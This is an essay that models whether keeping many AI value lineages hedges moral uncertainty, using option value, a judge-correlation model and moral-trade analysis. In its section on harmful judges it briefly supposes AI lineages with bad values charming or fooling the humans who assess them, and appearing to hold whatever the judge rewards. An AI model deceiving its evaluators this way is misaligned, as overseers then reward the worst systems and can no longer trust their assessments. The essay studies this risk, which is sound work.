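# Does keeping AI value systems diverse require someone to pick the best one later?

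## What it means to keep several AI value systems as a hedge

*A Thousand AI Constitutions*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how each AI laboratory now has its own constitution or model spec and uses it in the later stages of training. This document defines the values the laboratory wants its AIs to have. Some writers on AI governance worry that a single set of values could spread to most or all AI systems in use, so they propose that the world keep many kinds of AI with different values.

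One of several arguments for keeping AI value systems diverse is that we do not know which values are right. Committing the future to one set would therefore be rash, and variety at least keeps the good ones available. It is unclear whether variety would help by itself, or only if someone later works out which AI systems have the good values and gives those systems more influence.

### Value systems, lineages and moral uncertainty

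An AI's value system is easiest to see when two of its aims conflict. Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, treat every deployed model as implicitly ranking safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. They audited the default behaviour of 23 types of leading language model and asked 1,649 people in the United States to make trade-offs between the same values. People's priorities covered all five values, and the largest group made up less than a third of participants. A menu of two systems, one at the honesty extreme and one at the autonomy extreme, beat a menu of all 23 by 47% on mean regret (roughly, how far the best system on offer falls short of what a person wanted). Evidently, even a large set of models can have little variety in values. But the study measures what people want from AI, while a hedge against being wrong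 about values needs variety in answers about what is right.

Individual models go out of use quickly, so the argument concerns AI lineages, which are lines of AI systems in which each version passes its values and design on to its successors or copies. A company creates a lineage when it trains each new model on a lightly revised version of the last model's constitution. A lineage could also grow from its own earnings. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) models this in a simplified economy where AI agents' constitutions guide how they trade and expand, and works out which constitutions make up the population in the long run.

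Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral view is correct, or which one we would endorse after full reflection. Philosophers often express it as credences, or degrees of belief, spread over several ethical theories. *Accounting for Context* (2026), which applies this approach to AI, imagines a robot in a burning hospital where two rooms are on fire and the robot can deal with only one. A designer who is unsure which ethical theory is right can build that uncertainty into the robot. One way to do this is a moral parliament, in which delegates for different moral theories bargain or vote over what to do. AI Safety Book's *Moral uncertainty* recommends a moral parliament over hard-coded values, partly because it favours compromise over fanatical options.

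The diversity hedge means keeping AI lineages with different values in existence because we are unsure which values are right. A moral parliament deals with the same uncertainty inside a single system. The hedge is attractive because if a designer leaves an important moral view out of one system, every copy of that system lacks it too, but a separate lineage may have kept it.

### Other reasons for wanting variety

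The hedge is easily mixed up with other arguments for variety, as a recent example shows. *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* (Lehrer, 2025) asks for public policies that secure "the greatest possible diversity of AI models". Lehrer, who heads the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, would let general-purpose systems develop different moral temperaments through experience and feedback, within the law. Systems that perform surgery or use force would follow the code of the relevant profession. He argues that if all AIs shared the same assumptions, one design flaw could affect billions of systems, and that differences between them would help contain it. He also argues that a thousand AIs with different moral educations could debate and restrain one another.

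Lehrer doesn't name anyone who would later choose among these AIs, and his purposes don't require it. Firebreaks and mutual restraint work as long as the variety lasts, whichever system has the better values. The same is true of the ecosystem proposed in research reported by King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), in which AIs have different goals and counterbalance any system that turns harmful. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, argues for broad access to AI mainly because he regards concentrated power as the greatest risk.

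These arguments are about safety and power, and they could be right even if diversity fails as a hedge. A world of AIs that hold each other in check might avoid catastrophe and still devote nearly all its resources to things of little value. *A Thousand AI Constitutions* comes closer to arguing for the hedge. It gives four arguments for having each laboratory build many AIs on many constitutions, and one is that this avoids value lock-in, a state in which the values or institutions that govern the future can no longer be changed. Avoiding lock-in matters most to people who expect to learn something later that would make them want to change course.

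Lehrer also draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that there are many real goods and that some of them cannot be reconciled. This view differs from moral uncertainty, and a person can hold one without the other. A follower of Berlin may be sure that courage and compassion are both good, and may want AIs that stand for each. Someone who is morally uncertain suspects that some of the lineages are mistaken but does not know which.

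### A spread of holdings and an option

The word "hedge" covers two financial ideas that work differently. One is a spread of holdings. An investor who buys a little of every stock gains when one company does very well, without having predicted it, because they already own some of its shares. The other is an option, which is a right to act later and pays only when someone exercises it.

The first idea appears in If Anyone Builds It's *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, a page that accompanies a book on the dangers of advanced AI. The page grants that if we knew how to make one AI in ten good, we could perhaps get a tenth of the universe by making a great many AIs and hoping that the good ones strike a deal for us. To simplify, suppose that ten lineages each hold a tenth of all resources and keep it. One has the right values, and the other nine produce nothing of worth. Suppose also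 that value is linear, meaning that it grows in proportion to the resources devoted to it. The good lineage then achieves a tenth of the possible value, and nobody has had to identify it.

Giving everything to one lineage chosen at random would have a one-in-ten chance of the best outcome and a nine-in-ten chance of nothing, so its expected value is also a tenth. The equal spread removes the risk of total failure but doesn't raise the expected value. If we have some idea which lineage is right, the spread does worse than backing our favourite. Giving everything to a lineage with a one-in-five chance of being right has an expected value of a fifth, twice that of the equal spread. So a person with linear values who cares only about expected value gains nothing from fixed shares as such. The spread looks better to someone who thinks the first tenth of a good future matters more than the last,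 or who expects the good lineage to obtain more than its share by trading with the others.

Option value is the extra worth of being able to decide later, with better information. Economists usually explain it with an example from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). *TIØ 1*, a set of university lecture notes on energy finance, uses the same figures. A firm can build a factory for $1,600 that will make one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At a 10% interest rate, $200 a year starting next year is worth $200/0.1, or $2,000, today.

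If the firm builds now, it pays 1,600, sells one widget at once for 200, and can expect an average price of 200 from then on:

−1,600 + 200 + 2,000 = 600 dollars.

That is a profit, and a simple calculation would tell the firm to go ahead. But the firm can also wait a year, look at the price, and build only if it has gone up. Half the time it builds nothing and earns nothing. The other half it pays 1,600 a year from now, which is 1,455 in today's money, and receives 300 a year, which is worth 3,000:

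½ × (−1,455 + 3,000) = 773 dollars.

The option to wait is worth the difference, 173 dollars.

The firm gains the 173 dollars by seeing the price and acting on it, which spares it a losing factory in the half of cases where the price falls. Delay alone doesn't produce this gain. If the firm waits a year and then builds whatever the price, either because it never looked or because it had already signed the contract, its expected profit is −1,455 + 2,000 = 545 dollars, which is 55 less than if it had built straight away. If it waits, sees the price rise and then fails to build, it earns nothing.

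Keeping ten lineages also preserves the option of choosing one later. If somebody later identifies the good one and can transfer all the resources to it, the result is close to the best possible, less whatever the other nine have used up by then. If that person is only guessing, or if they identify the good one with certainty but nobody can move any resources, the expected result is a tenth of the best possible.

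Sometimes a hedge is of only one kind. A company that retires a model and stores its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) keeps an option on that model's values, but the stored model has no value as a holding because it controls nothing. A treaty that gave every lineage a share no one could ever alter would create holdings without any option to change them, so it would be lock-in despite the variety of lineages.

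MichaelA (2023) points out in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* that arguments for keeping options open are often too hasty. Waiting can be better than acting now only if we expect to know more later or expect the action to become more beneficial. Reversibility and option value are also matters of degree, because benefits shrink while we wait and opportunities pass. The mere survival of an AI lineage is therefore a weak guarantee, since restoring it to influence may become so difficult that most of the option's value is lost.

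### The best lineage and its possible judges

All of this assumes that some lineage is better than the others. Here, the best lineage is the one whose values are correct or, if no values are correct in themselves, the one whose values the person hedging would endorse on reflection. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, which analyzes how many people should hold power after a rapid advance in AI, defines the "correct" moral system as the one its author would endorse on reflection.

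The definition leaves open whether moral truth exists, and the argument about the hedge can too, because a later verdict could be right or wrong in either case. If there is a moral truth, everyone might agree on a lineage and be wrong. If there is only reflective endorsement, people can still be wrong about what they would endorse after reflection. But in that case the best lineage may differ from person to person, so a verdict that satisfies one person could be a loss for another.

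Keeping a variety of AI value systems also doesn't guarantee that any of them is good. *If Anyone Builds It* makes this its main objection. It argues that developers are nowhere near able to make even one AI in ten care about people in the right way, and that a thousand AIs with slightly different strange aims are no better than one. If that is true, variety doesn't help, whether we rely on several systems or choose one later.

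A judge, here, is any later process that sorts lineages by some standard, whether a person, an institution or a selection mechanism. Its work consists of recognition and amplification. Recognition is the ability to tell better lineages from worse, measured by how closely the judge's scores track true value. Amplification means moving resources, copies or authority to the lineage the judge favours. Failure in either loses the gain, as with the firm that never looked at the price and the firm that looked but did not build. Strong amplification with poor recognition could do real harm by concentrating resources on a mistake.

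The obvious candidates to choose among the systems later are human beings, acting as voters, officials, developers or customers. They might choose better after decades of further thought, or worse if their own values had decayed by then. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* raises that worry in a debate about space colonization, arguing that if the agents who decide in the future are indifferent or malicious, leaving the decision to them does nothing to prevent the harm they would cause.

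AI institutions are another possibility, for instance a panel of models that assesses other models. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue for a parliamentary approach to giving AI systems their values, and a similar body might rank lineages. The remaining candidate is fitness, the rate at which a lineage gains copies, resources or influence under competition. Competition amplifies fit lineages automatically, without deliberation, but whether it also favors good values depends on how closely fitness and value are correlated.

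People who accept that we are morally uncertain can still disagree about which of these judges the hedge needs, if any. One view is that it needs a deliberate judge. On this view, variety only keeps options available, and the good values stay as marginal as they were at the start unless someone can tell the better lineages from the worse and shift influence towards them.

Others think that nobody has to identify a good lineage from outside if it has a share of resources and can trade. On this view, the lineage can use its share well and gain more through moral trade, an exchange that leaves parties with different values each better off by their own values.

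On the third view, competition selects among the value systems. Beren (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, argues that cooperation is a strong competitive strategy and that human kindness and sense of justice grew out of it, so under the right conditions competing AIs might come to hold similar values without anyone choosing them.

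## The view that a later judge is required

The view that somebody must eventually choose among the lineages has a basis in environmental economics. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions, such as building on wild land. They asked how a planner should weigh development against preservation when the value of the preserved land is uncertain but will become clearer with time.

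An example with invented numbers shows their reasoning. If a planner develops a valley today, it earns 2 units this year and 10 next year. If the planner leaves it wild, it earns nothing this year, and next year the planner can either develop it after all and earn 10, or preserve it for good. The preserved valley will turn out to be worth either 16 or 2, with equal probability, so its average worth is 9. A planner who works only with averages concludes that development will still be the better choice next year, and therefore develops now, for a total of 12 instead of 10. But suppose the planner will learn the valley's true worth before next year's decision. Then waiting means preserving the valley when it is worth 16 and developing it when it is worth 2:

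½ × 16 + ½ × 10 = 13.

With learning, waiting is better than developing today. Waiting is worth 13 with learning and 10 without, and Arrow and Fisher called the 3-unit difference quasi-option value. Both papers concluded that a planner who replaces uncertain values with their averages will make the irreversible choice too often, even if the planner is not averse to risk.

Deleting a lineage, or handing all resources permanently to another one, is an irreversible choice of this kind. Keeping ten lineages going has a cost, because in the meantime resources flow to lineages with poor values. Quasi-option value is a reason to pay that cost, but only up to a point, and the general formula makes the limit clear:

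quasi-option value = (expected value of choosing after learning) − (value of the choice that looks best on average now).

Like the widget firm's gain from waiting, this difference disappears if nobody learns anything or nobody can act on it.

In the valley, the information arrives whatever the planner does, but this may not be true for AI. People might discover a lineage's actual values only after it has acted with real resources for some time. In that case, if they ran one lineage and stored the weights of nine others, they would learn mostly about the one they ran. They would learn more by running all ten, but that would cost more.

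### MacAskill's morally exploratory world

Arrow and Fisher's planner learns a fact about land. Some of what we would need to know about AI lineages is moral, so a defender of this view also has to explain how people learn more about morality. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, offers an explanation in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he argues for a "morally exploratory world". According to SuperSummary's study guide, such a world would protect free speech, keep a variety of cultures and try out different political systems, so that better norms gradually win out.

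In MacAskill's proposal, diversity supplies the candidates, and something else has to make the better ones prevail. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the relevant passages in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of the book. MacAskill denies that a society is morally superior because it has more children or grows faster. He thinks that moral views improve mainly through reason, reflection and empathy, and through people persuading one another by those means. He also thinks that laissez-faire would fail, because ideologies that brought military power and sought to eliminate their rivals would suppress all the others. Ideally, he would have a "long reflection", perhaps lasting many centuries, in which people are safe from catastrophe and debate what a good life is before they do anything irreversible. He therefore relies on moral argument to select the better views, and would have institutions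 protect it from competition.

Schmidt and Barrett (2023) apply the idea to institutions in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*. Because we are bad at predicting the distant future, they suggest that we might focus less on drafting ideal constitutions and more on making existing institutions "better at getting better", for example through experiments they can learn from.

Moral argument may not be a good judge. Dwarkesh Patel, in the podcast episode *Will MacAskill*, asked whether a long reflection might be dangerous, because if moral progress is a random walk and we have been lucky so far, a thousand more years of it could lose what we have gained. MacAskill answered that it is not a random walk, because having the best arguments does help a view win people over, though he called this "a weak force, unfortunately". Hanson is more doubtful. He sees little evidence that expert deliberation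 has driven past changes in values, and he fears that any central power strong enough to organize a long reflection could freeze the world's values.

MacAskill hopes to preserve a plurality of values, but Schliesser (2023) argues in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* that taking moral disagreement seriously also means tolerating close-minded and morally cautious views. People who hold such views may find the verdicts of a morally exploratory world repugnant and resist them. This is a political problem for any judge, and also a problem for using diversity as a hedge against uncertainty about values. Someone who is really uncertain should give some credence to traditions that regard constant moral experiment as a mistake, but admitting only exploratory lineages excludes those traditions from the start.

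### A model of what a judge adds

A simple model illustrates how much depends on the judge. Its numbers are not estimates.

Suppose that N lineages start with equal shares of all resources. The value that each would produce if it held everything follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with average μ and standard deviation s, which measures how much the lineages differ in value. Value is linear in resources, so if the shares stay equal, the expected total is μ for any number of lineages.

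Now a judge gives every lineage a score. The correlation between the scores and true value is r, which is 1 for a judge who ranks perfectly, 0 for one who guesses, and below 0 for one who tends to prefer the worse lineages. If we rescale the scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a lineage with a score of z has an expected value of μ + r·s·z. We multiply by r because a high score comes partly from merit and partly from the judge's mistakes.

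The judge picks the lineage with the highest score. Let m(N) be the average size of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. The judge's pick then has an expected value of μ + r·s·m(N). Finally, the judge takes a share a of every lineage's resources and gives it to the pick. The rest stays evenly spread and keeps its average value of μ, so the expected total is

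(1 − a)·μ + a·(μ + r·s·m(N)) = μ + a·r·s·m(N).

The gain over an even split is a·r·s·m(N). With ten lineages (m(N) = 1.54), a judge whose scores correlate 0.5 with true value (r = 0.5), and the power to move 40% of resources (a = 0.4), the gain is 0.4 × 0.5 × s × 1.54, or about 0.31s. With a perfect judge and the power to move all resources, the gain would be 1.54s, five times as much.

The formula is a product, so the gain is zero if r, a or s is zero. When s is zero, all the lineages are equally good or equally bad.

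The number of lineages matters less than one might expect. If the judge can move 40% of resources, the gains are as follows.

| Number of lineages | m(N) | Gain if r = 0.5 | Gain if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.11s | 0.18s |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31s | 0.49s |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50s | 0.80s |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65s | 1.04s |

With the judge at 0.5, going from ten lineages to a hundred raises the gain from 0.31s to 0.50s, and going from a hundred to a thousand adds only another 0.15s. Keeping ten lineages but improving the judge to 0.8 raises the gain to 0.49s, almost as much as going to a hundred lineages. Someone who accepts this view and has a limited budget should therefore soon stop founding new lineages and work on the judge instead.

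The table also assumes that new lineages differ from one another as much as the old ones do. The audit by Mitic and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. A hundred lineages trained on near-copies of one constitution would amount to far fewer than a hundred independent draws.

Choosing now is also a fairer comparison than an even split, which is easy to beat. Suppose people today could hand everything to their favourite lineage, and their judgement has a correlation of r₀ with true value. Their expected gain would be r₀·s·m(N), so waiting for the later judge is better only if a·r is greater than r₀. In the example a·r is 0.2, so choosing now is better if r₀ is above 0.2. In practice nobody today has the power to hand over everything, which counts in favour of waiting. Still, the later judge has to be enough wiser than we are to make up for whatever power to redirect resources the world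 loses in the meantime.

### Judges who make the hedge harmful

If r is negative, adding variety makes the outcome worse. A judge with a correlation of −0.2 who moves 40% of resources loses 0.12s with ten lineages and 0.20s with a hundred, because a larger field contains worse lineages for the judge to prefer. The correlation could be negative if people favoured the lineages they found most charming, and the lineages with the worst values had put the most effort into charm. The model treats competition as a judge with a large a and an unknown r, so competition could help or harm.

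A judge can do harm by trusting scores that mislead. This is consistent with I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility, because Good's agent knows how reliable its information is. A judge who knew that its scores had a correlation of −0.2 with true value could reverse the ranking and gain from it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) recalls Good's result and notes that the guarantee also fails when an agent's actions change the probabilities of the states it is trying to learn about. This could easily happen here, since a judge that announces what it will reward gives every lineage a reason to appear to have it.

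The model also assumes that the judge's errors follow a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. If the errors have heavy tails, huge mistakes are more common, and the top score becomes more likely to be a mistake as the number of lineages grows. Suppose r is still 0.5 in 99% of assessments, but in the other 1% a lineage fools the judge completely and receives an enormous score unrelated to its value. With ten lineages, there is a 90% chance that none fools the judge, and the expected gain falls only slightly, from 0.31s to 0.28s. With a hundred, that chance is 37%, and the gain falls from 0.50s to 0.18s. With a thousand, some lineage almost certainly fools the judge, and the gain is practically zero.

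In this version a hundred lineages are worse than ten, and the best number is a little over twenty. A cautious judge could reduce the loss by distrusting scores that look too good, or by dividing the resources among several high scorers. The result would be even worse if the lineages that fooled the judge had below-average values, as they might if honest lineages didn't try to fool it. But if true value has the heavy tails and the errors do not, an exceptional score is more likely to indicate an exceptional lineage, and the case for a large field is stronger than the table shows.

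### Bad futures may have no judge

The judge's presence has so far been an assumption of the model. The most serious difficulty for this view is that a judge may be least likely to exist in the futures that most need one.

The point comes from a debate about human extinction. Some people argued that we should make sure humanity survives even if we don't know whether its future will be good, because our descendants can think it over and stop if they find that stopping is best. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* collects several replies. It quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who observe that the option is worth something only if our descendants are wiser and less selfish than we are. But descendants like that would probably have managed things fairly well anyway. It also quotes Lukas Gloor, who writes that the argument secures good decisions "in precisely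 the one instance where it is least needed". He expects most future suffering to come from events that pass a point of no return, and much less from considered decisions.

The same reasoning applies to AI lineages. Suppose that good and bad futures are equally likely. In a good future a competent judge is present 90% of the time, and because most resources are already in decent hands, the judge gains only 1 unit. In a bad future the judge could gain 10 units but is present only 10% of the time. Someone in a hurry might multiply the averages. A judge is present half the time, and the average gain is 5.5, so the option would seem to be worth 2.75. The right calculation takes each future separately:

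½ × 0.9 × 1 + ½ × 0.1 × 10 = 0.95.

The hurried answer is almost three times too high because it ignores that a judge is less likely to be present when one is needed.

There are good reasons to expect this correlation. Schmidt and Barrett point out that unjust institutions tend to last because those who benefit from unequal power shape the rules in their short-term interest, and that a society that treats some members unfairly as sources of knowledge may be worse at learning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI could strengthen such regimes by processing vast amounts of data to identify dissenters, and how new technology could let people choose the preferences of later generations. A government that did both would remove critics who might have judged its favoured lineage and raise successors with no wish to judge it.

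Distance could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Anthony DiGiovanni, also quoted in the post on option value, notes that if people settle space before they have reflected together for long enough, the distances between the resulting civilizations could make it much harder to coordinate on any moral priority. A judge in one place might then have no way to influence lineages elsewhere.

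AI systems may also shape the people who are supposed to judge them. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model mathematically how norms change in a population that uses AI frequently, and they warn that alignment methods that do not adapt risk value lock-in. If that happened, people might still debate and vote on which lineage was best, but using standards that the dominant lineage had helped to set.

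Careful reflection doesn't guarantee a good choice either, because its result depends on where it starts. One commenter on the option value post imagines a civilization that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and reflects at length on whether they should be green or blue. The commenter adds that the option value argument is most convincing when the person making it will also make the later choice. Humanity as a whole is a different agent, and may choose the opposite of what that person would want. This matters particularly if the best lineage is the one that the person hedging would endorse on reflection, because a thoughtful, sincere judge can then still have a low r by that person's standard.

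### Middling futures

Defenders of a later judge can reply that the example contains only two kinds of future. Many possible futures lie between paradise and permanent tyranny, and they may have serious moral faults along with working courts, a free press, or at least some people who are willing to listen. Suppose that a third of futures are of this middling kind, with a judge present half the time who would gain 5 units, and that good and bad futures, with the same numbers as before, make up the other two thirds. The option is then worth

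(0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.1 × 10) ÷ 3 = 1.47.

More than half of this comes from the middling futures. Multiplying the averages would still exaggerate, at 2.67, but by much less than before.

Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker who campaigned against slavery, is a historical case of roughly this kind and MacAskill's main example of a moral entrepreneur. *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) opens with a passage in which MacAskill writes that people regarded Lay as an eccentric and that many mocked the abolitionists. Lay's society practised slavery on a vast scale, so by any decent standard it was in a very bad state, but it still tolerated a few people with better values, and others could be persuaded to agree with them. His example supports both the hedge and the need for a judge, since his views would have remained marginal if he had persuaded nobody. But it is only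 modest evidence that judges usually appear. MacAskill told Patel that the abolition of slavery is among the gains we could have lost.

Gloor also grants that option value has some weight, because our descendants may discover considerations that change how we think about the worst risks, and there may still be harm to prevent even after a long and successful reflection. Another commenter complained that the post's title is too broad, since its argument covers only the prevention of extinction and not other ways of keeping options open. This complaint has some force when applied to AI lineages. A judge of lineages only has to shift some resources from one lineage to another, which a moderately flawed society might manage, whereas the judge in the extinction debate has to persuade a whole civilization to stop existing or not to settle space.

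The two-future example also shows where effort would help most. Raising the chance of a judge in good futures from 90% to 100% adds 0.05 to the value of the option. Raising it in bad futures from 10% to 20% adds 0.5, ten times as much. If the view is right, its supporters should care most about judges that could survive in hostile conditions. They should also protect the judge as carefully as the lineages, since an archive of value systems has little option value if nobody is able or willing to consult it.

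*Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026), an essay that describes itself as highly speculative, proposes building this protection into AI. It would align AI to a constitutional mechanism that preserves the agents, institutions and spare resources that moral philosophy needs to keep developing, along with a minimum level of welfare for existing beings whose interests count. It argues against giving AI a final conception of the good or having it obey one party unconditionally. The mechanism would make a judge more likely to be present, but it wouldn't by itself make the judge's verdicts accurate. Someone would also have to install it before the future goes badly.

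### Learning one's own values

Economists usually describe quasi-option value as coming from learning facts about the world while one's values stay fixed. A judge of value systems also needs to learn about values. London and Mohseni give a formal account of when it is worthwhile to get clearer about the values that determine how good different outcomes are, which they call "axiological refinement". They prove that for a single agent, pausing to refine its values before acting has positive expected utility under quite general conditions.

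They illustrate the idea with an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange in the wild. At first each sees only two options, dividing the orange or fighting over it, and both expect dividing to be no better than fighting. Then the two consider what they want it for. The arborist wants the seeds, to propagate a rare specimen, and the baker wants the rind, for pastries. "Dividing the orange" turns out to include two quite different options, one that suits both of them and one that suits neither.

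This gain has the same source as the one in the valley. In London and Mohseni's framework, the value of a vaguely described option is the probability-weighted average of the values of the more specific options it covers. Suppose getting the seeds is worth 4 to the arborist, getting the rind is worth −4, and the two seem equally likely. Dividing the orange then has an average value of 0, the same as fighting. Once the arborist has distinguished the two arrangements, they can aim for the one worth 4. Choosing the best of several specific options is never worse than accepting their average, and it is usually better.

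This strengthens the case for waiting in one respect, because even if scientists knew everything about how each lineage behaves, people could still gain by working out more precisely what they value before choosing one. Until they do, a label such as "the lineage that respects autonomy" may cover very different futures, some of which they would reject at once if they saw them separately.

But the theorem covers only part of what a judge has to do. London and Mohseni's agent refines commitments it already endorses by making them more precise. It may expect its preferences to become clearer, but it cannot expect them to move in any particular direction. People whose values slowly shift to match those of a powerful AI system are not refining them in this sense, and the result does not imply that they gain. The agent also carries out its own decisions, so it never has to take resources from a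 lineage that wants to keep them.

London and Mohseni's results on interactions between two agents give less support to the need for a judge. When both agents refine their values, games that looked like pure conflict generally become ones in which both can gain, and bargains tend to improve for both. For example, the arborist takes the seeds and the baker takes the rind, without anyone having to decide whose values are better.

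## The view that shares and trade are enough

The main opposing view is that no judge is needed, because AI lineages could strike the same kind of bargain as the arborist and the baker. A good lineage would use its own share well and trade for more.

In the earlier example, a tenth of the resources produced only a tenth of the possible value, so shares alone give this view little support. The view depends on trade raising the value far above a tenth.

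### How moral trade works

Ord (2015) begins *Moral Trade* with two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animal suffering, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to the global poor and eats meat because it is convenient. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they value much more, and neither has to change the other's mind.

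Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, extends the idea to space. Suppose most people want a utopia of a familiar kind, and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the utilitarians all the other galaxies within reach, and both would get nearly everything they want. This might work even if the utilitarians were a small minority, because the majority has little use for distant galaxies and would trade them away for little in return. The essay compares the utilitarians to a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He controls a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, but he may end up with most of the coins because most owners would rather have his money.

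### Bodhisattvas, rivals and easygoers

Forethought's analysis of moral diversity includes a simple model of such trades, credited to MacAskill. The model has three types of powerholder. Bodhisattvas want to fill as much of the universe as possible with societies of diverse, flourishing beings, and the model treats their values as correct. Rivals also have linear values but want something that uses the same resources, such as galaxies full of copies of themselves. Easygoers have diminishing returns, so once the Milky Way is a pleasant place for humans, they care little about what happens elsewhere.

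An auction then distributes the resources of space. Easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, while bodhisattvas and rivals divide the distant galaxies, which stay cheap. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, and the average bodhisattva has the same resources as the average rival, the future contains a fraction B/(R + B) of the possible value.

Easygoers do not appear in this fraction, so trade can raise the good lineage's share well above what it started with. In the earlier example of ten lineages, one of them a bodhisattva, the good lineage gets nearly everything if the other nine are easygoers. If one of the nine is a rival, it gets half. With four rivals it gets a fifth, and with nine it gets only the tenth it started with.

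In practice we don't know how many powerholders of each type there will be. Suppose that each of N powerholders is independently a bodhisattva with probability p and a rival with probability q. The chance that all of them are easygoers is (1 − p − q)^N, and in that case nobody does anything valuable with the distant galaxies. Otherwise somebody bids for them, and each bidder has a probability of p/(p + q) of being a bodhisattva, so this is also the share that bodhisattvas can expect to win. The expected value is therefore

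p/(p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)^N).

If 1 in 10,000 powerholders is a bodhisattva and 1 in 10,000 is a rival, the expected value is about 0.09 with 1,000 powerholders, 0.43 with 10,000 and 0.5 with 100,000. After that, adding powerholders makes the outcome less variable but no better on average.

How common bodhisattvas are is very uncertain. Forethought guesses that between 0.1% and 50% of people are committed enough to doing good with most of their resources, that 10% to 50% of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1% to 100% of those who would have the right starting intuitions. Multiplying these gives a range from 1 in a million to 1 in 4. Given this range, if rivals are about as common as bodhisattvas, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders adds a similar amount of expected value, until the gains level off somewhere between 100,000 and 1 million powerholders.

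A larger group is also more likely to include a destroyer, someone willing and able to ruin the future for everybody, perhaps by setting off a physical catastrophe that spreads through the universe. In the model a single destroyer reduces the value to zero. If each powerholder is a destroyer with probability d, the expected value becomes

p/(p + q) × ((1 − d)^N − (1 − d − p − q)^N).

The table uses the same rates as before and an invented destroyer rate of 1 in 100,000.

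| Powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one actor could do so much damage. It guesses that the destroyer rate is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million, in which case adding powerholders helps until there are about 10,000. Based on its whole analysis, it estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and 1 million, though it suspects that the considerations it left out would favour a larger number.

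### From people to AI lineages

The powerholders counted in the model are humans who differ from one another as much as two randomly chosen people do. The model applies to AI lineages only under demanding conditions. A lineage has to own resources and be free to trade them. Archived weights own nothing, and if a developer decides everything a lineage does, the developer is the real powerholder. The lineages also have to vary independently. Forethought warns that the members of a small group that seized power would probably be much more alike than the people in its model. Lineages trained on near-copies of one constitution would also be too alike.

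Another difficulty is that there may be few lineages. The audit by Mitic and colleagues covered 23 types of model. Even if these were 23 independent lineages, their expected value at the rates used above would be about 0.002. A small number of lineages can work only if good ones are far more common among them than bodhisattvas are among people. If one lineage in ten is a bodhisattva and one in ten is a rival, ten lineages have an expected value of 0.45. Developers might reach such a rate by trying hard to instil good values, but *If Anyone Builds It* denies that they could get even one AI in ten right, and if p is zero, so is the expected value.

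Most lineages must also be easygoers. Forethought finds this somewhat plausible for humans, because most people today care little about distant galaxies. We have no similar reason to expect it of AI systems, especially if their developers train them to pursue open-ended goals.

### Goods that everyone values a little

Trade may still help when most lineages are rivals, if they have something in common. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) discusses goods, such as reduced poverty in distant countries, that many people want for moral reasons but nobody values enough to pay for alone.

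Suppose that each of N parties has one unit of resources. Each values a unit spent on its own private project at 1, and a unit that anyone spends on the shared good at m, which is less than 1. A party that acts alone spends its unit on the private project and gets a value of 1. If all of them agree to fund the shared good, N units go to it and each party gets m × N. The agreement benefits everyone if m × N is at least 1, so the condition is

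N ≥ 1/m.

In Forethought's example, a million people each own a galaxy and value copies of themselves a thousand times as much as the shared good. If they all fund the shared good instead of copies, each gets a thousand times as much value by their own standards.

Ten lineages would be in a much weaker position, because each would have to value the shared good at least a tenth as much as its favourite project. Forethought guesses that this ratio, m, is between one in a million and 1, with each factor of ten equally likely. If so, ten lineages have about a one-in-six chance of meeting the condition, and a thousand have an even chance.

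Meeting the condition isn't enough, because each party would do even better if the others contributed and it kept its own unit. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs fails if one party refuses, while a contract that needs only 90% to sign gives each party a reason to let the others sign instead. A party might even change itself to stop valuing the shared good, and then nobody would ask it to contribute. The developer of an AI lineage could perhaps do this in the next round of training. Forethought concludes that the most promising arrangement is to spread power widely under a government that can tax. Ten lineages could probably negotiate a unanimous contract more easily than a million people, but they would also gain less from it.

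A government that raises taxes has to know what the lineages value in common, which is easier than knowing which of them has the best values. But the lineages may not agree to fund the best good. For example, five of the ten lineages might descend from one ancestor and share a project that each values at 0.8, while all ten value something better at 0.2. The five would get 0.8 × 5 = 4 from a pact among themselves and only 0.2 × 10 = 2 from a pact with everyone, so they would choose the project they share.

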